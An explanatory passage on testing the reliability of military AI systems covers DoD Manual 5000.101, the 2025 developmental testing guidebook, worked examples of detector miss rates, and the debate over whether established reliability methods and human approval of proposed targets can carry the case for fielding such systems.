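If the drone moves to a new region and alerts rise from 13.5 to 30.5 percent of scenes, the estimated unfamiliar share u rises from 10 to 30 percent. Weighting the detector's miss rates for familiar and unfamiliar scenes by their new shares gives an overall miss rate of 15.5 percent, even if nobody in the field has noticed a missed truck. This assumes that the check and the detector perform as they did in testing. If 30 percent of scenes in the new region contain a kind of netting that the check flags only half the time, the formula would give an unfamiliar share of only 16 percent.

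### What the Pentagon's guidance requires

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, defines reliable AI as giving consistent and accurate outputs, recovering quickly from interruptions, and being tested within well-defined uses. The definition doesn't include a probability or a period of time, and the manual doesn't require an MTBF, a failure rate or a reliability growth curve for AI.

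The Department of Defense's AI manual presents its measures as additions to those in the department's general manual on test plans, which covers reliability growth. A drone program would therefore still track the drone's mean time between failures (MTBF) and measure its detector's accuracy separately. The AI manual provides no formula for combining the two.

The AI manual calls for growth only in the independent test dataset, which should become more comprehensive over time. This is sensible, but it can make an improving detector look worse. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of trucks in a test set of 1,000 familiar pictures. A year later, testers add 500 unfamiliar ones. By then, retraining has raised the detector's score from 95 to 96 percent on familiar pictures and from 60 to 65 percent on unfamiliar ones. Its overall score still falls from 95 to 86 percent. To track the detector's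 improvement, testers would have to keep part of the set unchanged and report results on the new pictures separately.

Several of the manual's other requirements resemble the adaptations above. Test plans must state when and how often developers train each model, which regression tests are needed, and how data and models have changed between versions. Programs must set criteria for more operational testing after fielding. Test organizations must support monitoring of fielded systems, including ways to disengage them or return to an earlier version, and enable timely detection of changes in the data. The manual suggests judging a test set partly by how much it differs from the training data and how closely it matches the operational environment, but it doesn't set a minimum for either.

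In its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense considers comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components and puts more emphasis on other kinds of evidence. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, adding mathematical proofs to physical tests, and letting early test results shape how troops will use the system. It exempts older AI with hand-written rules, since ordinary software tests work for that.

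These documents were still current in mid-2026. In July, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, showed the AI manual with no changes. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still included it in the rules for operational testing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for the guidebook in June.

Programs may be able to avoid some testing rules. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Barrier Removal Board that the Pentagon's AI strategy created in January 2026, which can waive testing requirements that don't come from statute. The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Running one system nonstop for 30 days without a failure would take up that whole period and support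 an MTBF of about 313 hours at 90 percent confidence. Running many copies would add hours, but the copies would share the same errors.

The manual also excludes generative AI, which the armed forces already use in combat. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a system called Maven, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. The Pentagon has since increased the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that its capacity to evaluate those models hasn't kept up.

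Staff cuts make the existing rules harder to enforce. GAO found in June 2026 that the previous year's cuts had weakened the operational test office's oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

### Reinterpretation or a different kind of argument

Pan and colleagues argue that established reliability methods remain a sound foundation for AI, and that engineers can begin without a new statistical method, mainly by reinterpreting existing terms. For example, stress can mean altered inputs, and repair can mean tighter limits on what a system may do. However, Pan and colleagues call for new measurements and safeguards for systems that act independently or change themselves.

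The other position is that test results for learned components don't generalize well enough, so the case for relying on a system has to rest partly on something else. The Pentagon's guidebook comes close to this view. One option is a mathematical proof. Suppose retraining has given the two-weight detector weights of 8 and 1, so that s = 8x₁ + x₂ − 4. Because a shadow value can't be negative, any patch with an outline value above 0.5 makes s positive, and the detector reports a truck. The proof covers every such patch, including those nobody has photographed, but a test is still needed to establish that a real truck under netting will have an outline value above 0.5.

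A program can also limit the harm from errors by restricting what the system may do. Suppose that one in 100 targets a system proposes is wrong, and a person has to approve each one. If the person rejects 95 percent of the wrong targets, one proposal in 2,000 leads to a mistaken approval, compared with one in 200 if the person rejects only half. Kane and Chaudhry warn that generative models encourage people to defer to them, because they present recommendations fluently and with precise coordinates. Any argument that human approval limits harm therefore depends on how often people approve wrong targets, and testers have to measure that rate with realistic workloads.

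Pan and colleagues have the stronger case when the version is fixed and the conditions are known. Testers can then define a failure, count exposure and calculate a margin of error for a detector much as they would for a missile. Applying the result to a later version or a different war is harder to justify, and Pan and colleagues effectively accept this limit by no longer relying on earlier evidence after a change.

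They also acknowledge that the field data needed to test their approach on AI agents don't yet exist. No repository links agents' failures to exposure, software version and operating conditions over time. Until one does, they consider their recommended safeguards for agents to be good engineering practice with an unmeasured effect on reliability in the field.
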